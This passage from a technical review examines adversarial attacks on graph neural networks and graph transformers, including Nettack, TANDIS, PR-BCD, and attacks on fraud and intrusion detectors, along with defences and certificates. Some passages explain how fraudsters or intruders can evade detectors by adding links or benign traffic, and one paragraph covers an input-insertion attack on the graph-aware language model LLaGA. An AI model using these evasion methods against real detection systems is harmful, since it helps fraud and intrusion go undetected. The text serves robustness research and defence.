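This is large when the eigenvalues λ_i and λ_j are close together. When they are equal, the choice of eigenvectors is arbitrary, and even a tiny edit can determine which ones are returned. For the 2 × 2 identity matrix, software may return (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Adding any nonzero number to one diagonal entry leaves only (1, 0) and (0, 1) as eigenvectors, up to sign and length. *A Survey of Graph Transformers* (2025) also describes Laplacian encodings as considerably unstable under small changes to the graph.

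### Attacks on graph transformers

Gradient-based attacks treat each possible edge as a number between 0 and 1 and compute how the loss changes with it. Hop counts jump from one integer to the next, so they have no such gradient. Foth and colleagues replaced such parts of each model with smooth versions that give the same output as the originals when every edge value is 0 or 1. For Graphormer, an edge with value 0.1 has length 10, so an edge with a low value rarely shortens a path. An earlier version, *Relaxing Graph Transformers for Adversarial Attacks*, covered three architectures, and the later one covers five.

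These were white-box evasion attacks. The main node-classification test used CLUSTER, a collection of artificial graphs with about 117 nodes each. Every graph has six clusters with one labelled node each, and the model must assign the other nodes to clusters. The attacker could change 1% of the edges (about 20) to lower accuracy across the whole graph. The table gives accuracy in per cent under the strongest version of each attack. In the last column, the attacker could not change the labelled nodes' edges.

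| Model | Encoding | No attack | Random changes | Gradient attack | Gradient attack, labelled nodes protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | Shortest paths | 77.9 | 66.5 | 46.8 | 60.0 |
| GRIT | Random walks | 79.0 | 69.1 | 44.1 | 65.3 |
| SAN | Laplacian | 76.1 | 65.7 | 53.9 | 62.9 |

The attacks clearly work, but distance probably has little to do with their success. Foth and colleagues found that most of the changes touched the labelled nodes, which any model would need for this task. Their comparison GCN had 16 layers, so it could probably reach across these small graphs too. For small attack budgets, the transformers were more robust than the message-passing models. In one test against single target nodes, the attacker could only change edges attached to the target's direct neighbours. None of the experiments compares nearby changes with distant ones.

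The transformers did worse on fake news detection, where each graph is a tree of accounts that retweeted a story and the model classifies the whole story. The attacker linked real accounts from other trees into the one under attack. With a budget of 10% of the edges, Graphormer's accuracy on celebrity news fell from 98% to 38%, while SAN's stayed above 87%. The GCN was more robust than some of the transformers. But a prediction about a whole graph has no k-hop boundary, so these results also provide little evidence about distant nodes.

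Dong and Qin (2026) provide a better test of distance in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*. Their models predicted which edges belong to a graph's minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of edges that connects all its nodes. Dong and Qin then added a second, random graph with no edge to the first, which can't change the correct answer for any original edge. Yet a graph transformer's answer for at least one original edge changed in 75.8% of cases, compared with 75.7% when a single edge joined the two graphs. On smaller graphs, a message-passing network's answers never changed in 9,090 cases without a connecting edge, but changed in 6.06% of cases with one.

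Nodes at infinite distance can change a transformer's output, even when nobody has chosen them to do harm. But much of this failure comes from graph size. The transformer had trained on graphs of 16 nodes, and these tests added 64 nodes to graphs of 64. When the original graph and the added nodes totalled 16 nodes, answers changed in less than 0.5% of the graphs that the model had solved perfectly. A transformer trained on 64-node graphs was in between, at 16%.

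LLaGA, a language model that can classify nodes, takes as input a sequence of nodes sampled from around the target and arranged in a fixed tree. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes an attack that inserts nodes from outside the target's two-hop neighbourhood into that sequence. One variant left LLaGA with 30% accuracy on Cora, 24% on CiteSeer and 76% on PubMed. Metattack, an established attack on the graph itself, left it with 44%, 50% and 73%. However, the insertion attack requires tampering with the software that prepares the model's input, which an ordinary user of a social network can't do.

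For node classification, operators can often avoid global attention. *Restricted Global-Aware Graph Filters Bridging GNNs and Transformer for Node Classification* finds that global attention does not significantly improve accuracy, and cites evidence that well-tuned classical networks match or beat graph transformers on the standard benchmarks.

### Predicting from the neighbourhood alone

A defender could also enforce the boundary by deleting everything outside it. *GNN Predictions on K-Hop Egonets Boosts Adversarial Robustness* (Vora, 2023) proposes k-HOP-PURIFY, a defence that takes four lines of code. To classify a node, it runs the model only on the node's egonet, which consists of the node, its k-hop neighbourhood and the edges among them. Vora reports better accuracy under both evasion and poisoning attacks.

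This is puzzling at first because a GCN's prediction is already local. The effect the defence can have depends on how the egonet's radius r compares with the number of layers k, and Vora's abstract doesn't give r.

- If r is k + 1 or more, a GCN's prediction is exactly the same as on the whole graph, because every node within k hops keeps all its edges. The defence does nothing.
- If r = k, only the degrees of the outermost nodes change. In the path example, a two-hop egonet leaves out e, and c's coefficient returns from 0.111 to 0.136. The defence cancels the degree effect but also gives more weight to any honest boundary account with many friends outside.
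- If r is less than k, the defence removes nodes that would otherwise count. With two layers and r = 1, it discards everything two hops away, which at Cora's average degree holds about 48% of the total coefficient.

For an ordinary GCN, using an egonet can therefore help against evasion only if its radius is no larger than the number of layers. A small radius blocks attacks that work through distant accounts, but it also discards the honest information those accounts supply. It does not block a new edge at the target, because the defender builds the egonet from the graph after the attack. In the path example, adding an edge between e and v lowers the margin by 0.41 in the full graph and by 0.42 in the one-hop egonet.

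The defence makes more sense for models with global reach. If a graph transformer receives only the egonet, and the defender recomputes its positional encodings there, anything outside can affect the prediction only by changing the egonet. Dong and Qin's experiments suggest that removing the outside nodes works better than restricting attention. When they limited attention to pairs of nodes within the same tightly connected piece of the graph, answers still changed in 11% of cases. Running the model separately on each piece eliminated the changes.

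Vora's results come from existing attacks in the DeepRobust library. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) tested seven popular defences against attacks tailored to each one, and most were little or no better than an undefended model. An attacker who knows about k-HOP-PURIFY can keep every change inside the egonet.

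## Why attackers usually work through the neighbourhood

An attack needs both sensitivity, which is how far an input moves the prediction, and access, which is who can change that input and by how much. Reversing the sign of the weights would flip every prediction in a two-class network, but an ordinary user can't change the weights. The same user can write posts and send friend requests, but each of these usually moves the prediction for a stranger only slightly.

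In the linearised GCN, the two appear side by side. Let C be the set of accounts whose features the attacker can change, and let r_u be the most by which the attacker can lower the signal of account u. With two classes, the attacker can make the model misclassify v if

$$\sum_{u \in C} [\hat{A}^k]_{vu}\, r_u > M_v$$

The coefficients and the margin M_v depend on the graph, its features and the model, while C and r_u describe the attacker. On the four-account path, where no signal can go below −1, an attacker who has hijacked both of v's friends can flip the prediction, but one who has hijacked only v narrowly fails.

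### The argument in five premises

The usual case for attacking the neighbourhood works by elimination.

1. An attacker must change something the prediction depends on, which means the weights, the target's features, its neighbours' features or the edges.
2. The operator holds the weights, and all nodes share them. Changing them takes access to the operator's system and affects many predictions at once.
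3. The target's features often belong to someone else, or the operator checks them.
4. The neighbourhood contains many records with many owners, and outsiders can often add links to it.
5. Changes in the neighbourhood move the prediction far enough.

For a GCN, the list of inputs in the first premise follows from the locality result. The other premises are about particular systems and attackers, and any of them can be false. Even if they are all true, they show only that the neighbourhood is the easiest input to reach. The prediction may be more sensitive to another input.

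### The weights and the target's own record

Most outsiders can't change a model's weights directly. Even for an attacker who can tamper with the memory of the machine running the model, *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues, 2023) cites an upper limit of 24 to 50 precise bit flips over several hours. An employee with write access to the model's files doesn't face this limit. The wide effects of changing weights are a drawback for someone who wants one account misclassified without anyone noticing, but they help a gang that wants the whole fraud detector to fail. Where the operator retrains on users' data, outsiders also influence the weights indirectly through what they post.

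Changing the target's neighbourhood can also affect predictions for nearby nodes, because a new edge at the target alters the inputs to those predictions. In *Cluster Attack* (2021), the attacker links fake nodes to the targets, and so also tries to keep the predictions for the targets' neighbours unchanged.

The premise about the target's record is the weakest of the five because the attacker may own the target node, as when a fraudster tries to keep their own account from being detected. Bahi observes that in fraud detection, the party who can add edges by creating accounts or transactions is also the one with the incentive to do it.

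Even fraudsters who can change their own features have a reason to work through their neighbours. Some of those features record the fraud itself, since someone who sells fake reviews has to post reviews. Links to legitimate accounts help hide the fraud without interfering with it. Suppose a fraudster and three linked accomplices each have a signal of +1 for "fraud", and a one-layer model takes a plain average over an account and its neighbours. The fraudster's score is 1. If the fraudster makes small payments to five legitimate accounts with signals of −1, the new links lower the score to (4 − 5)/9 ≈ −0.11. The model then classifies the fraudster as legitimate, even though the fraudster's own features haven't changed.

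### Access to neighbours and links

Adding to a neighbourhood is usually easier than editing what is already there. *PEANUT* (2026) describes changes to existing users, items or relationships as generally infeasible in social networks, citation graphs and recommendation systems, and adding new nodes as more practical. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) similarly states that editing existing elements requires permission and can trigger alarms. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) calls an attack that edits one existing node's features unrealistic because of the authority it requires. These papers favour attacks that add nodes, so the comparison supports their approach, but the point about permissions is surely right.

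A new account can't affect a GCN's prediction for the target until it links into the target's neighbourhood, and that link may need someone's consent. Attackers also can't choose any account they like, and *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) rejects the assumption that they can as unreasonable. Its attacker can reach only some of the nodes, can alter only a few of those, has a separate budget for each one, and sees neither the weights nor the predictions. Sharma and colleagues allow edge changes only among the target and a set of accessible nodes, which might be colluding bots or users with public profiles. In *Cluster Attack*, the attacker sees part of the graph, can query the model only a limited number of times, and adds one edge per target. The attacker's fake nodes never link to each other, because detectors find connected fakes more easily.

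Attacks are harder to analyse when the attacker controls only some nodes. For a linearised GCN, Mafi and colleagues proved which feature changes move the outputs furthest when the attacker can edit every node. When the attacker can edit only some, they suggest changing each node's features in proportion to the square root of its degree plus one. This is a rule of thumb, and they don't claim it is optimal.

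Having many neighbours also helps the attacker less than it might seem. Suppose one account in a hundred has a weak password, these accounts are scattered at random, and an attacker hijacks all of them. At Cora's average degree, the attacker has a 15% chance of controlling at least one of the 16 accounts within two hops of a given target. At Penn94's average degree, the attacker controls about 43 of the 4,300 accounts within two hops. But if all degrees are equal, the attacker holds on average about 1% of the total influence coefficient in both networks.

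The networks differ in how that 1% is spread across targets. In the sparse network, the attacker usually controls no account near a given target, but occasionally controls a direct friend with a coefficient of 0.08. In the dense network, each account has less influence, but the attacker can reach almost every target with a combined coefficient close to 0.01. Since signals range from −1 to +1, this is enough to flip only predictions whose margin is below about 0.02.

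### How often a few changes are enough

Ngo and colleagues provide the broadest test of whether changes to the graph move predictions far enough to cause misclassification. In more than 453,000 training runs, they compared seven edge attacks, including a simple baseline that uses no gradients. Each experiment targeted 50 nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack, chosen to include high and low degrees and wide and narrow margins. On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, a single edge change caused the model to misclassify 27.8% of the targets, averaged across the attacks and four undefended models. With five changes, the average rose to 52.2%.

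Targets with many neighbours were much harder to attack. In the poisoning experiments on these datasets, the average misclassification rate for high-degree nodes ranged from 5% to 28%. Defences also helped. GNNGuard, the best defence on the citation networks, kept the average misclassification rate to 5.0% when the attacker made a single change at inference.

On the larger and denser OGB-arXiv graph, the strongest attack still made a GCN misclassify 37% of target nodes with one change and 59% with five, so a higher average degree doesn't make a graph safe. But only three of the seven attacks finished on OGB-arXiv within the 120-hour limit.

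So in undefended models, changes near the target are large enough to alter the prediction for many poorly connected nodes, but much less often for well-connected ones. However, these experiments measure sensitivity, and they let the attacker change whichever edges it chooses. The attacks would succeed less often if some of those edges were out of reach.

### What researchers choose to study

Published attacks concentrate on the graph. Mafi and colleagues list a selection of eleven earlier attacks on node classification. Six change only edges, three add nodes, two change both edges and features, and none changes the stored weights. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018), a survey whose updated table runs to 2020, also lists mostly edge additions and deletions, with only a few feature changes and added nodes.

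Counts like these are weak evidence about what real attackers prefer. The survey defines an attack as a slight modification of the graph data, which excludes attacks on stored weights. Kummer and colleagues say that earlier work on graph neural networks had neglected the weights, although bit flips were already a well-known danger for image classifiers.

Researchers may focus on edges partly because an attack on them is more likely to count as a new problem. Every neural network has weights and input features, but edges distinguish graph networks. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019), which introduced the Metattack method, changes only edges, although it says the method could easily change features too.

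Changes near the target are also easy to test. In one experiment in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018), the attacker may delete a single edge within two hops of the target. At Cora's average degree, that leaves about 16 edges, so the attacker can find the best deletion by trying them all, and the paper includes this exhaustive search as a check. By comparison, Kipf and Welling's model for Cora has about 737,000 bits to flip if each weight takes 32 bits. The 2018 paper also argues that such a small change, with no features altered, probably leaves the node's true class the same. If the true class changed too, the model's new prediction could be correct.

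What attackers can access has also influenced the research. Mafi and colleagues say recent work has moved towards adding nodes because editing existing edges is often impractical. But the node-adding attacks in their list date from 2021 to 2023, and the two most recent attacks, from 2024 and 2025, edit the existing graph.

### Who can change what in four systems

The table shows who can normally change each input in four kinds of system. The first three rows describe how such services commonly work. The network traffic row follows *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti, 2024), which identifies the changes to the graph that an intruder could really make.

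| System | Target's own features | Neighbours' features | Adding a link | Removing a link | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | The account's owner | Each account's owner | Anyone, if the other user accepts | Either friend | The operator |
| Review or payment graph | The account's owner, who may be the fraudster | Other owners, including accomplices | Anyone who posts a review or sends a payment | The reviewer for a review, the operator for a payment | The operator |
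| Citation graph | The paper's authors, before publication | Other papers' authors, before publication | Anyone who publishes a paper citing the target | Only the publisher or database | Whoever runs the classifier |
| Network traffic | Whoever controls the sending machine | The senders of other traffic | Anyone who controls a machine on the network | Only someone inside the monitoring system | The security team |

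In all four systems, outsiders can add links more easily than they can remove other people's. An attack that only deletes edges is therefore unrealistic in most of them, even if it performs well on Cora.

Adding an edge is most likely to require the other party's consent in the social network. A payment usually needs no approval from the recipient, and a citation needs none from the cited authors. Kipf and Welling treated citations as undirected edges, so a new paper becomes a neighbour of every paper it cites. If messages passed only from cited papers to citing ones, a new paper could not affect the target by citing it.

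An attacker who hijacks an account can change whatever its owner can. Likewise, an intruder who has taken over one machine can send traffic from it to any other.

### Structural attacks on an intrusion detector

Network monitoring is a useful test of the argument because the intruder's access is fairly clear. The monitoring software summarises each communication between two machines as a flow, with features such as duration, byte count and packet count. Each node is a machine's address combined with a port number, and each flow is an edge between two nodes. The model labels each edge as benign or malicious using the representations of the nodes at its two ends. The target here is an edge rather than a node, but its prediction still depends on the surrounding graph.

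*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) considers an outsider who has already taken over a machine in the network. This intruder can't see the training data, the model's settings or its predictions, or interfere with the monitoring software. The detector is E-GraphSAGE, a version of GraphSAGE that uses edge features, with a separate classifier for each of 13 kinds of malicious activity. The traffic comes from two public datasets: CTU-13, which contains botnets in a medium-sized network, and TON-IoT, which covers internet-connected devices.

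| Attack | What the intruder does | Strengths tested | Effect on the undefended detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign edges | Sends harmless traffic from compromised machines to random ones | 1 to 20 flows | The most damaging in nearly all cases |
| Malicious edges | Sends more malicious traffic to random machines | 1 to 20 flows | Detection falls, but often recovers as the extra traffic forms a recognisable pattern |
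| Added nodes | Sends harmless traffic involving endpoints new to the graph | 1 to 1,000 new nodes | The least damaging, with an effect only above 100 new nodes |

The clearest case was a botnet called Menti. The detector caught all of its malicious flows without an attack, but only 2.7% on average across the attack strengths when the intruder added benign edges and left the malicious flows unchanged.

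The attacks differ greatly in size, so the poor result for added nodes may not conflict with the view that adding nodes is the practical way to attack a graph. Galli and colleagues took the attacks from the 2024 study, where the number of benign flows is set per compromised node and each combination of address and port is a separate node. In that study's test data, one flow per compromised node adds 201 edges to a graph of 8,558 edges for Menti, and 13,755 edges for another botnet, Neris.

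One new node with one flow, by contrast, adds a single edge to the whole graph, so most malicious flows have nothing new nearby. Venturi and colleagues found that the damage became clear mainly once the attack added 100 new nodes with five flows each, or 500 edges. The ranking may mostly reflect how many compromised nodes each attack touched, so it doesn't show that a link to a new node is weaker than a link to an existing one.

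Venturi and colleagues also tested attacks on the target's own features, which an intruder who controls the sending machine can change by making a flow last longer or padding it with junk bytes and packets. They increased four such features, alone and in combination, by amounts from 1 to 1,024. On CTU-13, the average detection rate of a random forest, a standard model that examines each flow separately, fell to about 10%, while the detection rates of the two graph models hardly changed. The increases were fixed in advance and not tailored to the graph models, so a better feature attack might do more damage. Still, these intruders had access to the target's features and did far better through its neighbourhood, which supports the argument's conclusion even where attackers can change the target's own record.

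Retraining the detector can reduce this advantage. Galli and colleagues trained it further on copies of benign flows moved to the least-connected nodes, which imitates the benign-edge attack. For Menti, average detection under that attack rose from 2.7% to 92.6%, and performance on clean traffic barely changed. They note that this kind of training generally works only against attacks similar to the training examples, and none of the retrained classifiers was perfect.

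Both studies added simulated flows to recorded traffic. They show what an intruder with this access could do, but neither documents a real case of someone evading a working graph-based detector this way.

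## Adding and removing edges near the target

Adding or removing an edge changes a GCN's prediction by changing which nodes' features reach the target and, through the nodes' degrees, how much weight the other nodes' features get.

### How one edge affects the whole sum

In the four-account path c–a–v–b, only c's signal counts against v's correct class, and c is two hops from v. Suppose an attacker links c directly to v.

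| Account | Signal | Coefficient before | Coefficient after |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | +1 | 0.389 | 0.354 |
| a | +1 | 0.222 | 0.265 |
| b | +1 | 0.340 | 0.265 |
| c | −1 | 0.136 | 0.265 |
| Margin of v | | 0.815 | 0.619 |

The coefficient of c almost doubles, which lowers the margin by 0.129. The other 0.067, about a third of the fall, comes from accounts whose features have not changed. The coefficient of b is smaller because v now has three friends instead of two, and the coefficient of a is larger because a walk from v can now also reach it through c.

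With a deletion, the two effects can partly cancel. If the attacker deletes the edge between v and b instead, v loses a contribution of 0.340, but the margin falls only to 0.590 because the coefficients of a and v rise.

The most damaging single change among these four accounts is linking c to b, even though that edge doesn't touch v. It lowers the margin to 0.556 because it gives c a second route to v and raises b's degree, which lowers the coefficients of both b and v. An attacker therefore can't choose edges just by looking for a new friend for v with the wrong features.

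### Nettack

Nettack, the attack that Zügner and colleagues introduced in 2018, calculates the effect of every change open to the attacker.

1. It trains a linearised two-layer GCN, the surrogate, on the clean graph and keeps the weights W.
2. For each edge the attacker could add or remove, and each feature it could flip, it calculates the target's scores after the change. It looks for the change that most raises the best wrong class relative to the original class.
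3. It makes that change and repeats step 2 until the budget runs out.
4. The real model then trains on the altered graph and classifies the target.

Step 2 is fast. The linearised score gives a feature's effect directly. For an edge, XW stays the same and only the target's row of Â² needs updating. Adding or removing an edge between m and n affects only the degrees of m and n and the walks that pass through them, so a short formula gives each new entry from the old one. The search is greedy and never undoes an earlier change, so it can miss a pair of edits that work well only together.

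The changes must also pass the two tests of whether they would stand out. The degree test is so strict that two samples from the same distribution would fail it 95% of the time. Nettack succeeded with or without the tests, but they changed the words it added to papers on neural networks from "david" to words such as "bayesian".

The degree test can miss large changes to a graph, despite its strictness. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two random edges can rewire a whole graph without changing its degree distribution.

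### Direct and influencer attacks

A direct attack changes the target's own features or the edges that touch it. An influencer attack changes only other nodes' features or edges that don't touch the target. Zügner and colleagues tested both attacks on Cora-ML, CiteSeer and PolBlogs, a network of political blogs with an average degree of 27.

For each of five random splits of the data, the experiment used 40 targets that the surrogate classified correctly: the ten with the widest margins, the ten with the narrowest and twenty chosen at random. The budget was the target's degree plus two. In the influencer attack, the attacker controlled five random nodes from the target's neighbourhood. The table gives the fraction of targets that a GCN still classified correctly after retraining.

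| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Simple gradient method, direct | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random new edges to other classes, direct | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

A direct attacker can change the target's edges as well as its features, and on the surrogate, edge changes did more damage than feature changes. Much of the direct attack's strength may therefore come from other nodes' features, which reach the target over new edges. So the gap between 0.01 and 0.67 on Cora-ML doesn't show that the target's own features matter more than its neighbours'. Testing the effect of the target's own features would require keeping the target's edges fixed.

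Even random new edges at the target did more damage than carefully chosen changes elsewhere, especially on PolBlogs. The direct attack also did significant damage when the attacker knew only the 10% of the graph nearest the target, whereas the influencer attack required knowledge of about 75%.

Because the attacker's budget grew with the target's degree, having many neighbours gave little protection. After the attack, the model correctly classified 0.3% of targets with one to five neighbours and 5% of those with more than 100. A high degree protected targets much better under the fixed budgets that Ngo and colleagues used.

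### Attacking without the model or the labels

Nettack needs labels to train its surrogate. The neighbourhood-replacing attack of Sharma and colleagues, called TANDIS, needs neither the labels nor the model.

The proof that finding the best edges is NP-hard uses a reduction from set cover, which asks whether some b of the given sets together contain every item on a list. For example, a graph can have a node for each set and each item, and an edge from each set to its items. Linking the target to a set then brings all of that set's items within two hops. Choosing the b links that bring the most items within two hops therefore means choosing the b sets that together cover the most items.

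TANDIS learns which edits to make, rather than simply taking the best edit at each step. For ordinary coverage problems, repeatedly taking the best next set reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. That guarantee doesn't apply here, partly because an extra edit can make the new neighbourhood more like the old one. TANDIS uses one network to turn each node's neighbourhood into a vector, so that it can measure changes as distances. A second network learns by trial and error which edge at the target will lead to the largest total change over several edits.

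With one edit per target, TANDIS lowered a GCN's accuracy by 19% of its original value on Cora, 33% on CiteSeer and 42% on PubMed. On Cora, accuracy fell from 81.6% to about 66%. GF-Attack, an earlier black-box method, lowered it by 5%, 5% and 37% on the same datasets. With 20 edits on Cora, the drops were close, at 58% for TANDIS and 54% for GF-Attack.

The attack's effect still depends on the model, even though the attacker doesn't need to know which model is used. One TANDIS edit on Cora lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy by only 2.6%. A large change in the neighbourhood evidently doesn't reliably change the prediction, as the example of befriending a celebrity suggested.

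### Attacks on large graphs

Gradient attacks usually store a number for every pair of nodes, because any pair could gain or lose an edge. For a citation network of 111 million papers, that would take 49 petabytes, while the existing edges fit into 32 gigabytes.

The PR-BCD attack of Geisler and colleagues avoids this by working on a random block of node pairs at a time, so its memory use depends on the block size rather than the square of the number of nodes. It gives each pair a probability of being flipped, uses the gradient to raise the probabilities of harmful flips, and then scales the probabilities to keep the expected number of flips within the budget. It keeps promising pairs in the block and replaces the others with new random pairs. After many rounds, it draws several sets of flips from the final probabilities and keeps the most damaging set.

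The table gives the percentage of single-node evasion attacks on a GCN that succeeded.

| Budget as a share of the target's degree | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | OGB-arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 38 | 42 | 92 |
| 50% | 65 | 66 | 100 |
| 100% | 96 | 85 | 100 |

The larger graph looks much more fragile partly because the budgets are relative. A quarter of the average degree is three or four edges on OGB-arXiv and only one or two on Cora-ML. Still, size alone doesn't protect a prediction. On the network of 111 million papers, Geisler and colleagues attacked a more scalable model called PPRGo, and attacks with a 25% budget succeeded about 90% of the time.

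Ngo and colleagues (2026) tested these attacks with fixed budgets, and their results are a better guide to what the attacks can currently do than success rates near 100%. On the small citation graphs, even five edge changes failed on almost half the targets, on average, in undefended models. Nettack's near-total success in 2018 was therefore partly due to its generous budget.

### Filtering and reweighting edges

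Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GJDNet*, found that attackers tend to add edges between dissimilar nodes in graphs where similar nodes usually link, and between similar nodes in graphs where dissimilar ones usually link. Many defences rely on this pattern, which lets them look for edges that don't fit the graph's usual connections.

- Jaccard-GCN deletes every edge whose two nodes have too few features in common.
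- SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps broad patterns of connection and tends to lose isolated odd links.
- ProGNN learns new edge weights together with the model. It favours a sparse, low-rank graph that stays close to the original and links similar nodes.
- GNNGuard compares nodes' representations in each layer and filters out messages between dissimilar ones.
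- Soft Median, the defence that Geisler and colleagues proposed, gives less weight to neighbours far from the median.

For neighbours with representations x_u of length D and a median x̄ taken separately for each number, the Soft Median's weights are

$$s_u = \frac{e^{-\|x_u-\bar{x}\|/(T\sqrt{D})}}{\sum_j e^{-\|x_j-\bar{x}\|/(T\sqrt{D})}}$$

where a smaller T makes the filter stricter. Suppose four honest neighbours each send the number 1 and an attacker's node sends −10. The plain average is −1.2, but with T = 1 the Soft Median is almost exactly 1. If the attacker adds five such nodes, however, the median itself becomes −10 and the result follows it.

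An attacker needs to control half the inputs to push the Soft Median arbitrarily far, and no aggregation of this kind can do better. But a prediction can flip long before that, so this property doesn't prove a model is robust. In tests on the network of 111 million papers, the Soft Median cut the attack's success rate from about 90% to 30% at a budget of 25%.

A similarity filter suits a citation network better than a fraud network, where links between dissimilar accounts can be part of the evidence.

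### Attacks that adapt to the defence

An attacker who knows that a filter deletes edges between dissimilar nodes can choose edges that the filter will keep. Defence papers rarely tested such attacks. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* examined seven defences, including the five above, chosen from a list of 49. It compared attacks tailored to these defences with standard attacks, in which the changes are planned on an ordinary GCN.

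The tailored attacks used full knowledge of the model and its defence. Where part of a defence gave unusable gradients, the attack used a smoother approximation of that part to choose its changes, which were then tested against the complete defence. For single targets, the most effective method was usually to try every possible edge change at the target or one of its direct neighbours, make the most damaging one, and repeat. This is Nettack's greedy search with the defended model in place of the surrogate.

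The paper measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. Adaptive attacks reduced that area by 40% on average, and almost half of the defences did worse than a well-tuned undefended GCN. SVD-GCN failed most completely, with its accuracy falling below 24% when a whole-graph attack changed 2% of the edges in Cora-ML. Working out a first successful attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

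Among the tailored attacks, adding links to high-degree nodes was especially effective against SVD-GCN, whereas deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, the Soft Median and GRAND, a defence based on random changes during training. This makes sense for a defence that filters edges, because it can discard a suspicious edge but can't restore a missing one. These three defences may do better in practice than in the tests, because outsiders can often add edges but seldom delete other people's.

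Full knowledge of a defence is also a strong assumption. Jaccard-GCN may still help against an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. But an operator can't count on the defence staying secret, and a good result against standard attacks is little evidence of how well it works against an attacker who knows about the filter.

GJDNet, a newer defence by Cui and colleagues, compares each node with its neighbours in three separate learned spaces. In each space, it ignores neighbours whose similarity to the node is far from typical. It also draws a sphere around each class and can refuse to classify a node outside all of them. Under Min-Max, a global attack, it was the most accurate of ten models on Cora, CiteSeer and Amazon Photo at every attack strength, but another defence beat it on PubMed once the attacker changed 10% of the edges. Under Nettack on Cora, its accuracy stayed stable while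 the other models' accuracy fell.

These results are promising, but Cui and colleagues describe no attack tailored to GJDNet. An attacker who knew the filtering rule could look for new neighbours of typical similarity. GJDNet also switches its filter off for nodes with very few neighbours, because there is too little to compare, and a few edges can affect these nodes most.

The evidence for pruning edges by a learned score is weaker. Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, trains a GCN and looks for edges whose ends are close in the input graph but far apart in the model's representations. Wang then removes the worst 20% of edges from CiteSeer and trains a new model, with these accuracies in per cent.

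| Edges added by the attacker | Original graph | Pruned graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 66.2 |
| 5% | 67.6 | 66.3 |
| 10% | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| About 15%, the attack's maximum | 66.2 | 66.3 |

The pruned graph's accuracy hardly changes under attack, as Wang emphasises, but it is lower than the original graph's at every attack strength except the last, where it is 0.1 points higher. A model that ignored edges would be even more stable, so a defence also needs good accuracy to be worth using. The attack also wasn't tailored to the pruning.

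### Edge certificates

A certificate proves that a prediction is safe from every attack within a stated budget, including attacks by someone who knows the defence. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because a better attack might succeed.

Checking every case works for a tiny graph but quickly becomes impossible for larger ones. The four accounts in the path have six possible edges between them. Adding or removing any one of these edges leaves v's margin at 0.556 or more, so no single edit among the four accounts can flip the prediction. In Cora, by contrast, there are about 10¹⁵ ways to choose five edge changes at a single target.

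Randomised smoothing avoids the enumeration. In a simple version, the operator makes many copies of the graph, deletes each edge in each copy with probability q, classifies the target in every copy and takes a majority vote. Let g be the share of votes for the winning class. If an attacker adds Δ edges anywhere in the graph, the chance that a copy loses all of them is q^Δ. Such a copy is just like a random copy of the clean graph, so the winning class's new share g′ satisfies

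$$g' \ge q^{\Delta} g$$

As long as the right-hand side is above one half, the vote can't change. With q = 0.9 and g = 0.95, this holds for up to six added edges, since 0.9⁶ × 0.95 ≈ 0.505. A similar argument for deletions gives

$$g' \ge \frac{g-(1-q^{\Delta})}{q^{\Delta}}$$

which guarantees the same vote after up to 21 deletions.

However, each copy has lost 90% of its edges, so a target with four friends keeps an average of 0.4 friends, and the model must rely mostly on the target's own features. With q = 0.5, each copy would keep more of the neighbourhood, but the same 95% vote couldn't guarantee that the prediction would stay the same after even one added edge, because 0.5 × 0.95 is below one half.

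The operator also has to estimate g from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level. Geisler and colleagues warn that smoothing may be too slow for very large graphs because it runs the model many times. They also found that the Soft Median can increase the number of changes a certificate covers, so an operator can combine the two defences.

### When the edits change the right answer

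An attack is supposed to make the model wrong without changing the correct answer. A person can check that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but the same check is hard to do for graphs. Gosch and colleagues argue that the number of edge changes commonly allowed is often large enough to change the correct answer too.

They studied artificial graphs in which two nodes share an edge with probability p_same if they belong to the same class and p_diff if they don't. The features are random numbers whose average depends on the class. Because these rules are known, so is the best possible classifier. If the two classes are equally large and edges are rare, the log-odds that it assigns to class y over the other class are approximately

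$$\text{evidence from features} + (n_y - n_{\text{other}})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{same}}}{p_{\text{diff}}}$$

where n_y and n_other count the target's neighbours in the two classes. Each added or deleted edge at the target changes the difference n_y − n_other by one.

If the features are uninformative and all d neighbours belong to class y, d + 1 edits are enough to make the other class more likely. Nettack's budget is d + 2 edits, which exceeds this number. A model that changes its prediction after those d + 1 edits has responded correctly to the graph it received. Strong evidence for y from the features raises the number of edits required.

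Gosch and colleagues count a change to the graph as adversarial only if the model's prediction was correct beforehand and the change alters that prediction but not the best possible classifier's. For most nodes in their artificial graphs, the usual budgets also allowed many changes that altered the best classifier's prediction. All the graph neural networks they tested often kept their old prediction after such changes, which Gosch and colleagues call over-robustness. Earlier experiments therefore counted some over-robustness as robustness.

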